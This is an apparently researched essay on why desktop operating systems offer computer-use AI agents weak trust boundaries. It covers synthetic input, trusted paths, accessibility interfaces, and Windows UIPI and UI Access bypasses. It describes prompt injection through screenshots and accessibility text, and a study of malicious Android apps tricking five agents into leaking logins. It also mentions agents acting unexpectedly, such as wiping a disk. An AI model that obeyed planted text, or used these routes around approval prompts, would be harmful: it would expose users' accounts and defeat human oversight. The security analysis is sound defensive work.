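# The operating system as part of a computer-use agent's trust boundary

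## What a computer-use agent trusts when it runs on a desktop

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI, which sells models that can do this, suggests using them to fill out forms, test how an application behaves and complete tasks inside programs. These agents are appealing because they can operate almost any visible program, even if its developers didn't plan for it.

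A computer-use agent's generality comes with dependence on the operating system (Windows, macOS or Linux), which composes the picture the agent reads and delivers the clicks it sends. The operating system's designers largely assumed that a person sits at the desk and that programs running under that person's account do what the person wants. These assumptions fit an agent badly because its actions depend partly on text that strangers wrote.

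In security engineering, a trust boundary is a line in a system that data or commands should not cross unchecked, because one side deserves less trust than the other. An ordinary desktop has strong boundaries between users, and between users and the core of the system, but few where an agent would need them.

### One turn of the loop

In the setup described in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a Claude model acts on the desktop only through an application written by the developer, which engineers often call the harness. The harness sends the model the user's request and a set of 17 possible actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking or typing. The model replies with the actions it requests, and the harness performs them and returns the results. This repeats until the model answers without requesting another action.

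An agent's turn begins with a screenshot. On Windows, Windows.Graphics.Capture can supply it. Microsoft's *Screen capture* explains that this component takes frames from a whole display or a single window. The user picks the source in a system dialog, and Windows draws a yellow border around whatever a program is capturing. Anthropic's reference set-up runs on Linux, where a virtual display server (Xvfb) renders a desktop that needs no monitor. Both methods produce a grid of pixels with no record of which program drew which part. A genuine system dialog, an advertisement and an e-mail from a stranger all arrive in one image. The screenshot therefore discards most of the input's provenance, the record of where each piece came from, before the model sees it.

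The harness then adds the screenshot to the model's context, which is the running transcript of instructions, images and results that the model works from. No special operating system component guards this step. The harness is an ordinary program that uses ordinary memory and an ordinary network connection. It may also alter the image for good reasons. For example, Anthropic requires developers to shrink screenshots that exceed its size limits and to scale the model's coordinates back up afterwards. The model has no independent view of the screen to check the image against.

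Then the model chooses an action, usually on the vendor's servers and beyond the local operating system's control. To do this safely, it must separate the user's instructions from the other content it sees, which is difficult. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes what such an agent observes as "mixed-trust by default", because a single stream can hold the user's wishes, harmless interface text, deceptive prompts and the output of a compromised tool. Prompt injection is text or images in this material that the model wrongly treats as instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content even when they conflict with what the user asked. The company has trained its models to resist such commands, and it runs classifiers over returned screenshots. When a classifier flags something, it steers the model to check whether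 the instruction really came from the user. Even with these safeguards, Anthropic tells developers to keep the model away from sensitive data.

The model returns an action such as "left click at 512, 742", and the harness has to turn it into an event on the machine. Keyboard and mouse events produced by software rather than by a person at a device are called synthetic input. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends a variant in which the model writes short scripts for the harness to run, using libraries such as PyAutoGUI. PyAutoGUI hides the differences between operating systems. According to its documentation, it uses the Windows programming interface on Windows, Cocoa on macOS and the X11 window system on Linux.

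Windows programs can simulate keyboard and mouse input with a function called SendInput, which, according to Microsoft's reference documentation, inserts events into the keyboard or mouse input stream. Microsoft's *How do I simulate input without SendInput?* (2010), a post on the company's developer blog, calls the function "just a backdoor into the same input mechanism" that device drivers use to report the user's actions. Microsoft (2025) repeated on the same blog that the system treats synthetic input like real input. A program cannot inject input into another program that Windows ranks at a higher integrity level. Otherwise, the receiving program ordinarily handles an injected click as if the user had made it.

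Both directions of the loop depend on input integrity, meaning that a program's input came from the claimed source and was not altered on the way. The loop does not guarantee this at either end. The model cannot establish who wrote the text on the screen, and the application that receives a click cannot reliably tell who decided to make it.

Finally, the harness captures the screen again so that the model can check the result. Anthropic notes that Claude sometimes skips this check and assumes the action worked, and suggests prompting it to evaluate a new screenshot after each step. The model can also request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, which the harness runs in order before returning any results to the model. A batch can therefore complete a multi-step operation in one turn, and Anthropic advises developers who want human approval to ask for it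 before each action in the batch.

### Why the account is the unit of trust

Operating systems readily accept a program's clicks because of a decision about whom to defend against that is older than the graphical desktop. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them would be able to write and run their own programs, and one might be an enemy agent. Anderson argued that commercial systems could not withstand such a person because their designers had assumed a benign environment and built controls only to contain accidents and errors.

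Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Every time a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what is allowed. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each subject (whoever is asking), a column for each object (whatever they are asking for), and the permitted operations in the cells. The mechanism that does the comparing has to meet three requirements:

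- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must invoke it always, with no exceptions.
- It must be small enough for analysis and testing that are demonstrably complete.

Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell machine of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check did not always apply. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely. Several exercises in breaking into the system had already succeeded, so it was not safe from tampering either.

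The row of the table matters most for agents. Anderson's stated aim was to limit a program to whatever an outside authority had permitted "for the user on whose behalf the program is executed", so the program stands in for the user. Anderson also allowed programs to be subjects in their own right, and defined permissions as based on the user, the program's function or both. Desktop systems mostly adopted the part about users.

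*Microsoft Windows Security*, a Microsoft Press chapter on the system's design, lists among the aims of Windows that user programs should not harm the operating system or other users' programs. It does not mention harm to other programs of the same user. Microsoft's list of security boundaries reflects the same priority. A security boundary is a separation that a vendor undertakes to defend and patch, as opposed to a feature that only makes attacks harder. The list includes the boundaries between users, between sessions (separate logged-in environments, each with its own desktop, clipboard and input), between ordinary programs and the system kernel, and between virtual machines.

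Windows also has a process boundary, whose stated goal is to stop an "unauthorized" process from tampering with another, but programs that the same user started generally have that authorization already. Programs that run inside an AppContainer, a Windows sandbox that limits a program to a declared set of capabilities, are more strongly separated, but much traditional desktop software runs outside one. Microsoft does not treat User Account Control, the prompt that asks for consent before system-wide changes, as a boundary. It classes the prompt as defence in depth and by default issues no security update when someone finds a way round it.

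A program's ambient authority is the set of permissions it has simply because of the account it runs under, whatever task it is doing. This did not do much harm while people chose their programs with some care and each program did roughly one job. An agent, however, does whatever the task seems to require, and it draws on the whole account to do it. On a typical set-up, an agent asked to rename holiday photographs can also open the mail program, read the tax folder and use any website where the browser is still logged in. Chen and colleagues distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. For example, the model may select a click at a pair of coordinates, but if a button marked "Confirm transfer" is there, the click carries the account holder's full authority to move money.

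Alpert (2025) points out in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop* that separate accounts act as a security boundary, but nearly everyone does all their work in one account. Desktop systems have some protections inside the account, such as the permission a program needs before it can record the screen, but an agent must be exempted from most of them to be useful. There is no good way to give it access to everything except the password manager, the bank and a few files of credentials. A December 2025 essay, *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, adds that people rarely share such complete privileges even with people they trust, and proposes giving the agent its own account.

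Both vendors' guides recommend running the agent in an isolated environment, where it inherits only what that environment contains. Logging in to an account weakens this protection, because an agent in a container can then act on the same mail account as one on a laptop. Anthropic warns that using applications that require a login raises the risk of bad outcomes from prompt injection.

### The deputy and the path

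A reference monitor can work correctly and still allow harm if the program making a request has permission to do what it requests. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, from the time-sharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had a licence to write files in the system directory where it was stored, so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

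Every check worked as designed. Hardy blamed the failure on the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, with no way to indicate which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that can be tricked into using it for someone else. Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" between these two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and authorize its use. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and could not give it one for the billing file without having one.

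An agent reading a web page is in much the same position as the compiler. The problem is worse for the agent because it takes in whole sentences through the same image that carries everything else, while the compiler took a file name through an input meant for file names. Capabilities would help considerably by narrowing what the agent can access, but they would not control how it uses that access. An agent with a legitimate token for sending mail could still send the wrong message because a web page suggested it.

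A trusted path is a channel between the user and the operating system that other programs cannot imitate or intercept. It addresses a weakness that Anderson expressly set aside. The reference monitor relies on the system having identified its users correctly and on communication between the users and the system being protected. The US Department of Defense (1985) made the trusted path a formal requirement in the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (the "Orange Book"), a standard for grading secure systems.

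The Department of Defense's *Orange Book Appendices* set stricter requirements for a trusted path at higher grades. At class B2, a system needs a trusted path for login, and only the user may start it. At class B3, the path must be available whenever the user needs a sure connection to the system, such as when changing security level, and it must be "unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". The current US glossary entry, NIST's *trusted path*, keeps the essential requirements that only the user or the system's security functions can activate the mechanism and that untrusted software cannot imitate it.

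The Windows secure attention sequence, Ctrl+Alt+Delete, is a descendant of this. According to Microsoft's documentation, services and applications can simulate the sequence only where the computer's local security policy permits it. An agent works by synthetic input, so a path that blocks software that imitates a user also blocks the agent. Either a person steps in at that point, or an administrator opens the path to software and makes it less trustworthy.

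### Three threats

The remote author writes content that the agent will read, such as a web page, an e-mail, a shared document, or the text inside an image. This person has no account on the machine and runs no code there, so all the harm comes through prompt injection, which exploits authority the agent already holds. The classical idea that fits is Hardy's confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone else. Anderson's monitor offers little help, because the remote author never appears in the table. The only subject making requests is the user's account, which has permission. OpenAI tells developers that text in a page or document cannot grant permission or override the user's instructions. This rule is sound, but the operating system does not enforce it, because it does not interpret the text.

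An unprivileged program on the same machine is a more familiar adversary. It has no administrative rights, typically runs in the user's own account, and may have arrived as a free utility or hidden inside something useful. It shares the screen that the agent reads and the input system through which the agent acts. The trusted path addresses part of this threat by preventing a program from impersonating the system to the user, or the user to the system. The reference monitor addresses another part, hostile programs that run under the attacker's own account, as in Anderson's malicious-user threat. But when a hostile program runs in the victim's account, the monitor grants it the victim's rights. Whoever runs a program gives it their authority, which Hardy recognized as the Trojan horse problem, a companion to the confused deputy.

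An agent can make a hostile program in the user's account more dangerous when the agent has access that the program lacks. The user may have let the agent record the screen or control other applications, or the agent may be logged in to services on other machines. A program that can influence what the agent sees or does may then be able to use permissions that the operating system would have refused it directly. For many other attacks, the agent makes nothing worse, because a hostile program in the user's account already has the access it needs. This is roughly the reasoning behind Microsoft's list of boundaries.

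An agent can cause harm through its own mistakes, without an attacker. Anthropic says the known limitations of its computer-use tool include wrong coordinates, wrong choices of tool and unexpected actions to solve a problem, and that reliability may fall when the agent works with several applications at once. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* cites a case in which a Google agent inadvertently wiped a user's entire disk. The essay's source is a Reddit post, so the case illustrates the kind of accident to expect but not how often it happens.

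None of the classical ideas was aimed mainly at accidents and errors. The controls that were, which Anderson judged inadequate in 1972, worked mainly by keeping one user's mistakes from affecting other users. They do little to help someone whose agent deletes the wrong folder in their own account. Capabilities would help more, because an agent that holds a token for one folder cannot delete another. But the operating system cannot distinguish a mistaken deletion from an intended one inside that folder, because both arrive as the same request.

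## Generated keyboard and mouse input

When an agent's harness issues a click or key press, Windows, Linux and macOS can each keep some trace that software generated it. The trace seldom reaches the application in a form it would detect, and it never includes the reason for the input.

### A click on Windows

When the harness calls SendInput, the event enters at the bottom level of the Windows input system. Higher layers then find the window that is under the pointer or has the keyboard focus and put a message in that program's queue. Microsoft explains that SendInput plays no part in these later steps.

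Windows marks software-generated input with an "injected" flag. Other programs can read the flag if they have installed a low-level hook, a function that Windows calls before it delivers each key press or mouse movement. The message that reaches an ordinary window does not carry this flag. Since Windows 8, a program has been able to check separately whether the message it is handling came from hardware or software. But Windows reports input from approved assistive tools as hardware input, and an ordinary application has no particular reason to check. The check would show only that some program made the click, not which one.

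The flag also depends on the event entering through SendInput or something similar. Key presses from a driver that presents itself as a keyboard enter lower down, so they look like a person's. So do those from a USB gadget that types or a virtual machine's virtual keyboard. In *Keyboard Filter Driver. Identify 'injected' input?* (2016), a thread on a driver developers' forum, one reply says that key presses should travel up from the keyboard drivers through the window system, but that "no one verifies the chain is complete". The reply is not official documentation, but it fits the design, in which Windows trusts its drivers.

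### Shatter attacks and the ranking of programs

Windows programs take messages from a queue and act on them. Many messages report something the user did, but programs also use them to control one another's windows. Before Windows Vista, any program on the user's desktop could send messages to any window there. According to Google Project Zero (2026), this became dangerous when a privileged program, such as a system service, displayed a window on that desktop. A program with few rights could then operate the privileged one, and some messages could make it run code that the sender had supplied. A paper published in August 2002 named this the shatter attack.

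Microsoft agreed that the attack worked but said the mistake was to put a highly privileged service on a shared desktop, because services on the same desktop were peers by design. That December, a patch blocked some ways of attacking through services that came with Windows but did not change the message system.

Vista moved system services off the user's desktop and introduced Mandatory Integrity Control, which gives every program and every object (such as a file) a level, usually Low, Medium, High or System. Ordinary programs run at Medium, and programs the user has allowed to act as administrator run at High. By default, a program cannot write to an object above its own level, as Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* sets out.

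User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) extends the ranking to windows. It stops a program from sending most messages to the windows of a higher-ranked program, and SendInput obeys the same rule. The higher program can choose to accept particular messages from below, according to Microsoft's *What is User Interface Privilege Isolation (UIPI) on Vista*. For typical programs, the rules for sending clicks work out as follows:

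| Sender | To a sandboxed document viewer (Low) | To a mail program (Medium) | To an installer with administrator rights (High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed document viewer (Low) | Yes | No | No |
| Agent's harness, started normally (Medium) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent's harness, started as administrator (High) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Screen reader with the assistive exemption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

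An agent started normally therefore cannot finish an installation that needs administrator rights, and it may be unable to determine why. Microsoft warns that when UIPI blocks SendInput, neither the return value nor the error code identifies UIPI as the cause. The model may detect only that the button did not respond, and try again. Starting the harness as administrator avoids the block, but it also lets an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection operate every administrator window on the desktop.

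UIPI does not block generated input between programs at the same integrity level, and most of the programs an agent uses run at the same level. A hostile utility running at Medium integrity can click in the browser, the mail program and the agent's own windows. If the harness shows its approval prompt in an ordinary window, the utility can click "Allow".

### The exemption for assistive tools

UIPI stopped screen readers and similar tools started by an ordinary user from reading an administrator window or pressing its buttons. To fix this, Microsoft added a flag called UI Access, which exempts a program from many of UIPI's restrictions. Microsoft's *User Account Control* lists what the flag allows, including sending input to any application window and reading input meant for programs at every integrity level.

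Google Project Zero describes three conditions for receiving the flag:

- The program must request it in its manifest, a description built into the program file.
- It must carry a digital signature that the computer trusts.
- It must sit in a folder that only administrators can normally change, such as Program Files.

Windows grants the flag without asking the user, because the user might need the assistive tool to answer the question. None of the conditions requires the program to be an assistive tool. The signing certificate needs no special approval from Microsoft, so the maker of a computer-use agent could meet all three conditions with an ordinary installer. This would be convenient for the agent's users, but it would also let the agent send input to windows that UIPI was built to protect.

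### Whether Windows treats the ranking as a security boundary

Microsoft has fairly consistently said that the ranking is not a security boundary. Neowin's *Microsoft: UAC not a Security Feature* quotes Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, writing that elevations and integrity levels "don't define a security boundary". Ways around them, however easy, were therefore not security bugs. He explained that Microsoft had deliberately left openings in Vista for compatibility and ease of use. Under Microsoft's current servicing criteria, last revised in May 2026, a component is a boundary only if the document names it as one, and the document does not mention UIPI.

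In practice, UIPI still blocks a lot of unwanted input. But an agent's developer shouldn't assume that Medium programs can never influence High ones, because Microsoft has not promised to fix cases where they can.

Microsoft has since tried to make the step up to administrator a real boundary. Its new Administrator Protection feature runs approved programs under a separate, hidden administrator account, so they no longer share files and settings with the user's ordinary programs. Google Project Zero found nine ways to bypass it and traced five to UI Access. Windows still ran assistive programs under the ordinary user's account but at High integrity, and a program at that level could take over others on the same desktop, even those running under another account. An attacker who gained control of an assistive program could therefore become administrator without the user seeing a prompt.

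Microsoft fixed all nine bypasses, and assistive programs now run with a reduced version of the hidden administrator's rights. As of 1 December 2025, Microsoft had switched the feature off because of an application compatibility problem, which Google Project Zero thought was probably unrelated to the bypasses.

### Linux and macOS

On Linux, the handling of generated input depends on the desktop's window system. X11, which dates from the 1980s, normally lets any program that connects to it watch the keyboard, read the contents of other windows and generate input. A program can generate input in two main ways. It can send an event directly to a window, but X11 marks such events in a way the receiving program can see, and some terminal programs ignore them. It can also use an extension called XTEST, which feeds events in as if they came from a device. Programs that use the newer input interface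 can identify XTEST as the source, but most handle the input without checking.

In everyday use, X11 has no equivalent of integrity levels. An extension can mark some programs as untrusted, but local desktops seldom use it. In a set-up like Anthropic's reference environment, which runs on an X11 display, any program connected to the display can click the same buttons as the agent. The container around the display may protect the rest of the machine, but it does not isolate the programs inside it from each other.

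In Wayland, which has replaced X11 on many Linux desktops, a single program called the compositor draws the screen and decides where input goes. An application receives only the events meant for its own windows, and the core protocol gives it no way to observe other applications' input or generate input for them. Older X11 applications still run through a compatibility layer, where they can usually observe and control one another as before. An automation library written for X11 works on those applications but not on native Wayland ones.

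Remote-control tools and agents need an approved way in, and the usual one is the remote desktop portal. It works in roughly this order:

1. The program asks the portal for a session and says which devices it wants to control, such as a keyboard and pointer.
2. The desktop shows the user a dialog.
3. If the user agrees, the program can send events to the compositor for as long as the session lasts.
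4. The program may also ask the desktop to remember the answer, so that later sessions can start without a dialog.

The consent covers devices and does not limit which applications the program may operate or what it may do in them. The compositor can identify events that came through the portal, but the application receives an ordinary pointer event with no field for its source. Some compositors also support protocols that let a program create a virtual keyboard or pointer without this dialog.

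A program can also generate input below the window system by using uinput, a component of the Linux kernel, to create a virtual keyboard or mouse. The compositor reads this device much as it reads a physical one. The kernel lists the device as virtual, so the compositor could detect the difference, but the application cannot. By default, most systems let only administrators use uinput. Once an administrator gives an agent's account access to it, Wayland's restrictions on generated input no longer apply to that agent or to other programs running under the account.

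On macOS, a program can create an input event and post it to the system, but only after the user gives the program permission to control the computer. The event can include the process ID of the program that posted it, so a macOS application can learn more about an event's origin than a Wayland application can. However, the application has to check for the ID, and the ID identifies only the harness.

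### Guessing the source from behaviour

A receiver with no reliable label can still look for patterns in the input. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested this on agents that work through browser automation. A classifier using only the rate of mouse events and the variation in click duration identified every agent in the test and had no false positives, at every level of evasion tested. The patterns came from how automation software generates events, not from how the model reasons. An agent that sends input through the operating system generates events differently, so the result may not carry over to desktop agents.

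*FP-Agent* (2026) found that agents' typing also differed substantially from that of humans, and that the number of input events helped to separate agents that press keys one by one from those that paste text or set it directly. A bank could ask for another check when it detects such signs. However, they are a weak basis for input integrity, because a harness can change its timing and because knowing that an agent clicked does not show whether the user wanted it to.

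### Prompts an agent cannot answer

When a program asks for administrator rights, Windows by default dims the screen and shows the request on a separate "secure desktop". Ordinary programs cannot draw over the prompt there, and their synthetic input cannot move the pointer or click the prompt's buttons. This is a working trusted path in at least one direction, because a "Yes" that Windows receives there did not come from an ordinary program on the user's desktop.

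Windows offers less protection against fake prompts. A hostile program can draw a convincing copy of the dimmed screen and ask for a password, though administrators can counter this by requiring Ctrl+Alt+Delete before anyone enters credentials. macOS ignores generated clicks on some of its own permission dialogs. Protection on Linux varies by desktop, and under X11 a password window has little defence against other programs on the display.

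An agent's harness cannot take a screenshot of this prompt or click on it, so the agent must wait for a person to respond. Organisations that want unattended agents may be tempted to turn off the secure desktop or the prompts, or to start the agent with administrator rights. Windows also has a policy, off by default, that lets programs with UI Access show the prompt on the ordinary desktop, which helps with remote support. Each of these changes replaces a decision about one program at one moment with a standing permission.

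Pausing for a person's approval helps only if that person can judge the request. The Windows prompt names the program requesting administrator rights and its publisher, but does not show why the agent started it. A user who has been away from the desk may see a properly signed installer and approve it, unaware that a web page led the agent to run it. The trusted path has still worked as designed, since a person did approve. Most of what an agent can do in the user's own account never triggers such a prompt.

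### Proving that a person was there

Researchers tried to extend this kind of assurance to everyday actions long before computer-use agents existed. They mostly worried about malware that sends spam or moves money from an infected computer as if the owner had done it.

In *Not-a-Bot*, Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2009) looked for evidence that a person had recently touched the machine. They put a program, the attester, beneath the operating system, where it could monitor the physical keyboard and mouse even if everything above it was compromised. The attester had fewer than 500 lines of code, and the whole trusted layer had about 30,000. A security chip released the attester's signing key only if the correct code had started.

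Before sending a message, a mail program requests a signed statement from the attester of the form ⟨d, n, δₘ, δₖ, σ, C⟩. Here d is a digest that identifies the exact content, n is a number that prevents reuse, and δₘ and δₖ are the times since the last mouse and keyboard activity. The signature σ covers those four values, and the certificate C authenticates the attester. The receiving server recomputes the digest, checks the signature and confirms that the activity was recent enough. For web clicks, the limit was one second.

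Gummadi and colleagues tested the idea on a month of keyboard and mouse records from 328 computers at Intel, combined with traces of malicious traffic. They assumed that the malware would adapt to the scheme, but the scheme still cut the spam that got past a tuned filter by more than 92% without misclassifying any legitimate mail. It also identified 89% of automated requests in a simulated attack on web servers and more than 87% of fraudulent advertising clicks.

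Not-a-Bot's main weakness is that it infers intent from timing. Malware can wait until the user types something and then use that activity to obtain a statement for its own message. The attester limits this by issuing at most one statement per second, which seriously hinders a spammer who wants to send tens of thousands of messages but not an attacker who needs to make a single bank transfer.

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) ties the user's action to a particular permission instead. An application that needs to take a picture includes a camera button supplied by the system. Clicking the button takes the picture and grants permission for that one picture. The system draws the button, keeps other programs from covering it and activates it only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. The system also delivers input only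 from physical devices, and no application can generate input for another.

The researchers examined 631 publicly known vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox and identified those involving access to resources such as the user's files and devices. Their design would have prevented 36 of the 44 in Chrome and 25 of the 26 in Firefox. They also looked at 100 popular Android applications and judged that only five needed permanent access to such resources. Under their design, an application could still trick people into pressing location buttons, for instance by using them as the circles in a game of tic-tac-toe, but it could not press them itself.

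Jang, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Gyrus*, argued that a click is not enough evidence of what the user wants. A user may click a payment button to send $2 to a friend, while malware changes the request to send $2,000 to a stranger. Both earlier designs would allow the changed request. Gyrus therefore checks outgoing data against what the user saw on screen.

Gyrus runs the user's applications in a virtual machine and assumes malware may control everything inside it. A trusted system outside the virtual machine draws its own copy of each text box on top of the application's. The user reads and corrects this copy while typing as usual. When the user physically clicks "Send", Gyrus compares the outgoing network traffic with the displayed text and blocks anything that does not match. If text changes while it is scrolled out of sight, the box's border turns from green to red.

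Gyrus stopped every attack that Jang and colleagues tried, including malware that sent spam by e-mail, instant messenger and Facebook, and scripts that submitted forged content to Gmail and PayPal. It took 39 milliseconds on average to process a key press, and web pages loaded about 6% more slowly. But each application needs its own description of what each button sends, and the method works only when the text on the screen appears in the network traffic in a fairly simple form. Gyrus also can't stop an attacker who steals the user's password from making a payment on another computer.

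### When the user has delegated the clicking

All three schemes treat software that clicks on its own as impersonating the user, but someone who uses a computer-use agent has asked it to click for them. A user might, for example, go to lunch after telling an agent to pay an electricity bill.

Under Not-a-Bot, the agent gets no statement from the attester because nobody has touched the keyboard, so the bank may treat the payment as automated. If the user stays and writes a letter in another window, the attester does issue a statement for the agent's payment, but it bases that statement on typing meant for the letter. Not-a-Bot does allow a simple kind of delegation for scripts that send e-mail. The user can press a reserved key combination to approve a number of future messages in advance. The attester holds these approvals for a particular process and ties each one to a message only when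 the script sends it. The user therefore approves the messages without seeing them, and malware that poses as the script can use up the quota.

User-driven access control is a worse fit because its central rule, that no application can generate input for another, excludes computer-use agents altogether. Roesner and colleagues did allow for scheduled and permanent permissions, which an agent could use, but acknowledged that these are harder to keep narrow because no user action accompanies each use. Few of the applications they studied needed such permissions, but an agent working alone would need them for nearly every action.

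In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual ways of asking for permission don't suit agents. Asking at installation requires the developer to know what the program will need, and asking frequently defeats the purpose of automation. They propose a model that predicts what the user would decide. Trained on data from a study of 205 people, it was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time for its high-confidence predictions. The model predicts decisions about sharing data, not clicking. A user might accept that accuracy for sharing an e-mail address, but an error rate of about one in seven would be far too high for payments. Even a correct prediction would show only what the user would probably have wanted, which is weaker evidence than an actual approval.

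Gyrus remains more useful, but its guarantee changes. As designed, it would block the agent's payment because no physical click accompanied it. If the agent were moved to the trusted side and its clicks were accepted as the user's, Gyrus would confirm that the bank received the amount and recipient the agent had entered. This helps against malware that alters the outgoing payment. But if a fake bill had tricked the agent into entering the wrong recipient, the screen and the traffic would match and the payment would go through. Gyrus relied on the user to read the text on the screen, and here the user is away.

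Delegation therefore breaks the link between physical input and the user's intent that these schemes relied on. One way to restore it is to let the agent do the routine work and ask a person to approve the important steps. *I-HITL* (2026) describes a way to bind a human approval to one exact message, with a proof that the receiving service can check. The person must see the action on a trusted display. The paper criticises an existing product from World, a company that verifies that people are human, because the agent writes the description that the person sees and nothing ties that description to the proof. The strong form of *I-HITL* is meant to remain secure even if the person tries to delegate the approval itself to the agent. That would suit a bank that wants a human decision on large transfers, but it would frustrate an honest user who wants to delegate them.

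An agent can also identify itself as an agent instead of acting as its user. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design, not yet implemented, in which an agent proves its identity with a key held in hardware, and a mandate from the user lists the actions that need a person's approval. A service can then distinguish the agent from its user and apply suitable limits. The hardware stops an attacker from copying the key, but most desktop systems have no way to prove which program requested a signature. A hostile program in the user's account might therefore obtain signatures from the agent's key, much as it can already use synthetic input to click the agent's buttons.

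## Accessibility interfaces and the permission to control other apps

An accessibility interface is an operating system interface, built for assistive technology, that lets one program read and operate the windows of another. An agent can use it to get a written description of a window and press a button without moving the pointer. An agent that works from screenshots has to find the button in the image before it can click on it.

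### What the interface exposes

Windows, macOS, Linux and Android each have their own accessibility interface, but all of them work in broadly the same way. Each application describes its windows as a tree, with the window at the root and panels, lists, buttons and text boxes branching from it. An item in the tree usually has:

- a role, such as button, checkbox or heading
- a name, such as "Send"
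- a value or state, such as the text in a box or whether a checkbox is ticked
- a position on the screen
- the actions it supports, such as pressing, scrolling or setting text

For example, the tree for an e-mail window might contain a text box named "To" with Alice's address as its value, a larger box holding the message, and a button named "Send" that supports pressing. A screen reader reads these details aloud to a blind user, who moves from item to item with the keyboard. The interface also notifies the screen reader when something changes, so it can announce a new message or repeat letters as the user types them.

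A screen reader needs this access to almost everything. Its user may open any program, and someone who cannot see the screen cannot easily get past a window that the screen reader cannot read. Some of the most important windows, such as payment forms and security warnings, are also the most sensitive. Operating systems therefore give assistive tools far more access than most programs need. The UI Access exemption on Windows, which lets a screen reader operate administrator windows, exists for the same reason.

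Agents benefit from this breadth too. Names and roles are already text, which language models handle well, and an agent can ask to press a particular item without estimating its coordinates. But games and remote desktops may expose very little of their accessibility tree, and developers sometimes leave buttons without names. Many agents therefore combine the tree with screenshots. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes Android agents that use both, alongside others that rely on only one.

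Unlike a screenshot, the accessibility tree on a desktop usually lets the harness find out which program supplied an item, so it can distinguish a web page's text from a system dialog's. However, each program writes its own names and values, and the operating system does not check them, so a button named "Cancel" could send a payment. The browser also supplies the tree for a whole web page, so a shop's own text and a stranger's review are both attributed to the browser.

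A program can request an action through the accessibility interface without generating a mouse or keyboard event. Windows then has no event to flag as synthetic, and the application receives much the same request that a screen reader would send.

Accessibility interfaces create two separate risks for agents. Another program may use the interface to spy on the agent or interfere with it, and the model may treat text that a stranger has put in the accessibility tree as instructions. Permissions can help prevent the spying and interference, but they cannot stop a model from following instructions in text it has permission to read.

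### Other programs that use the interface

A hostile program with accessibility access can read the same content and press the same controls as the user. Windows lets ordinary programs at the same integrity level do this to one another without asking the user, and Linux desktops are often similarly open. Android and macOS require the user to turn on access for each program. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* advises people to grant access only to apps they know and trust, because these apps can also get at contacts, calendars and other information.

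Researchers examined these risks long before agents used the interfaces. *A11y Attacks*, a 2014 paper by Yeongjin Jang and colleagues, described twelve attacks across Windows, Ubuntu Linux, iOS and Android ("a11y" is a common abbreviation for accessibility). The attacks included ways to bypass User Account Control on Windows and the sandboxes that separate apps on iOS and Android. Accessibility features had added new routes for input and output, which the systems checked less carefully than the old ones. The researchers thought this would be hard to fix, because designers had to trade security against compatibility, usability and cost.

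*Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, 2017) showed that an Android app with two permissions, one to draw over other apps and one to use the accessibility interface, could control both what the user saw and how the phone responded. Such an app could steal passwords and install a second app with every permission turned on. Android automatically granted the drawing permission to apps from Google's store, and an app could use it to trick the user into granting the accessibility permission. None of the 20 people in a user study noticed the attack. Google updated its malware scanner to block such apps and said the next version of Android would contain further protections.

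Criminals also use the accessibility interface. Zhang and colleagues cite a tool that Xu and colleagues built to analyse thousands of Android apps that abuse accessibility and to identify their victims and methods. Zhang and colleagues also cite a defence by Huang and colleagues that runs accessibility features in sandboxed modules and controls where the data can go, so an assistive tool can keep its functions without unlimited use of everything it reads. A similar arrangement might suit agents, although an agent normally has to send what it reads to a model on someone else's servers.

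### Five Android agents and a malicious app

The names, passwords and messages that an agent enters for the user are a new target for malicious apps. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2026 on five open-source agents: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Together the projects had more than 37,000 stars on GitHub.

Each agent runs on a PC. It fetches screenshots from the phone and sends taps and typing back through the Android Debug Bridge, a connection Google provides for software developers. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the user had installed a malicious app, which ran in the background without administrative control of the phone. They tried seven attacks, with 20 trials for each agent, on phones running Android 14 and 15.

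| What the malicious app did | Permission it needed | Agents affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed text that a person would not notice (two attacks) | Drawing over other apps | 5 of 5 | The model read the planted text |
| Imitated a login page | Accessibility | 5 of 5 | The agent entered the user's login details |
| Altered a saved screenshot | Shared storage | 4 of 5 | The model read the planted text |
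| Intercepted text on its way to the phone's keyboard software | None | 3 of 5 | Private details from a calendar entry leaked |
| Received accessibility notices about typed text | Accessibility | 5 of 5 | A payee's name leaked |
| Planted text that the PC treated as a command | Depended on how the app planted it | 4 of 5 | A program ran on the PC |

Every agent was vulnerable to at least six of the seven attacks. The attacks that leaked typed text or login details succeeded in all 20 trials against each affected agent.

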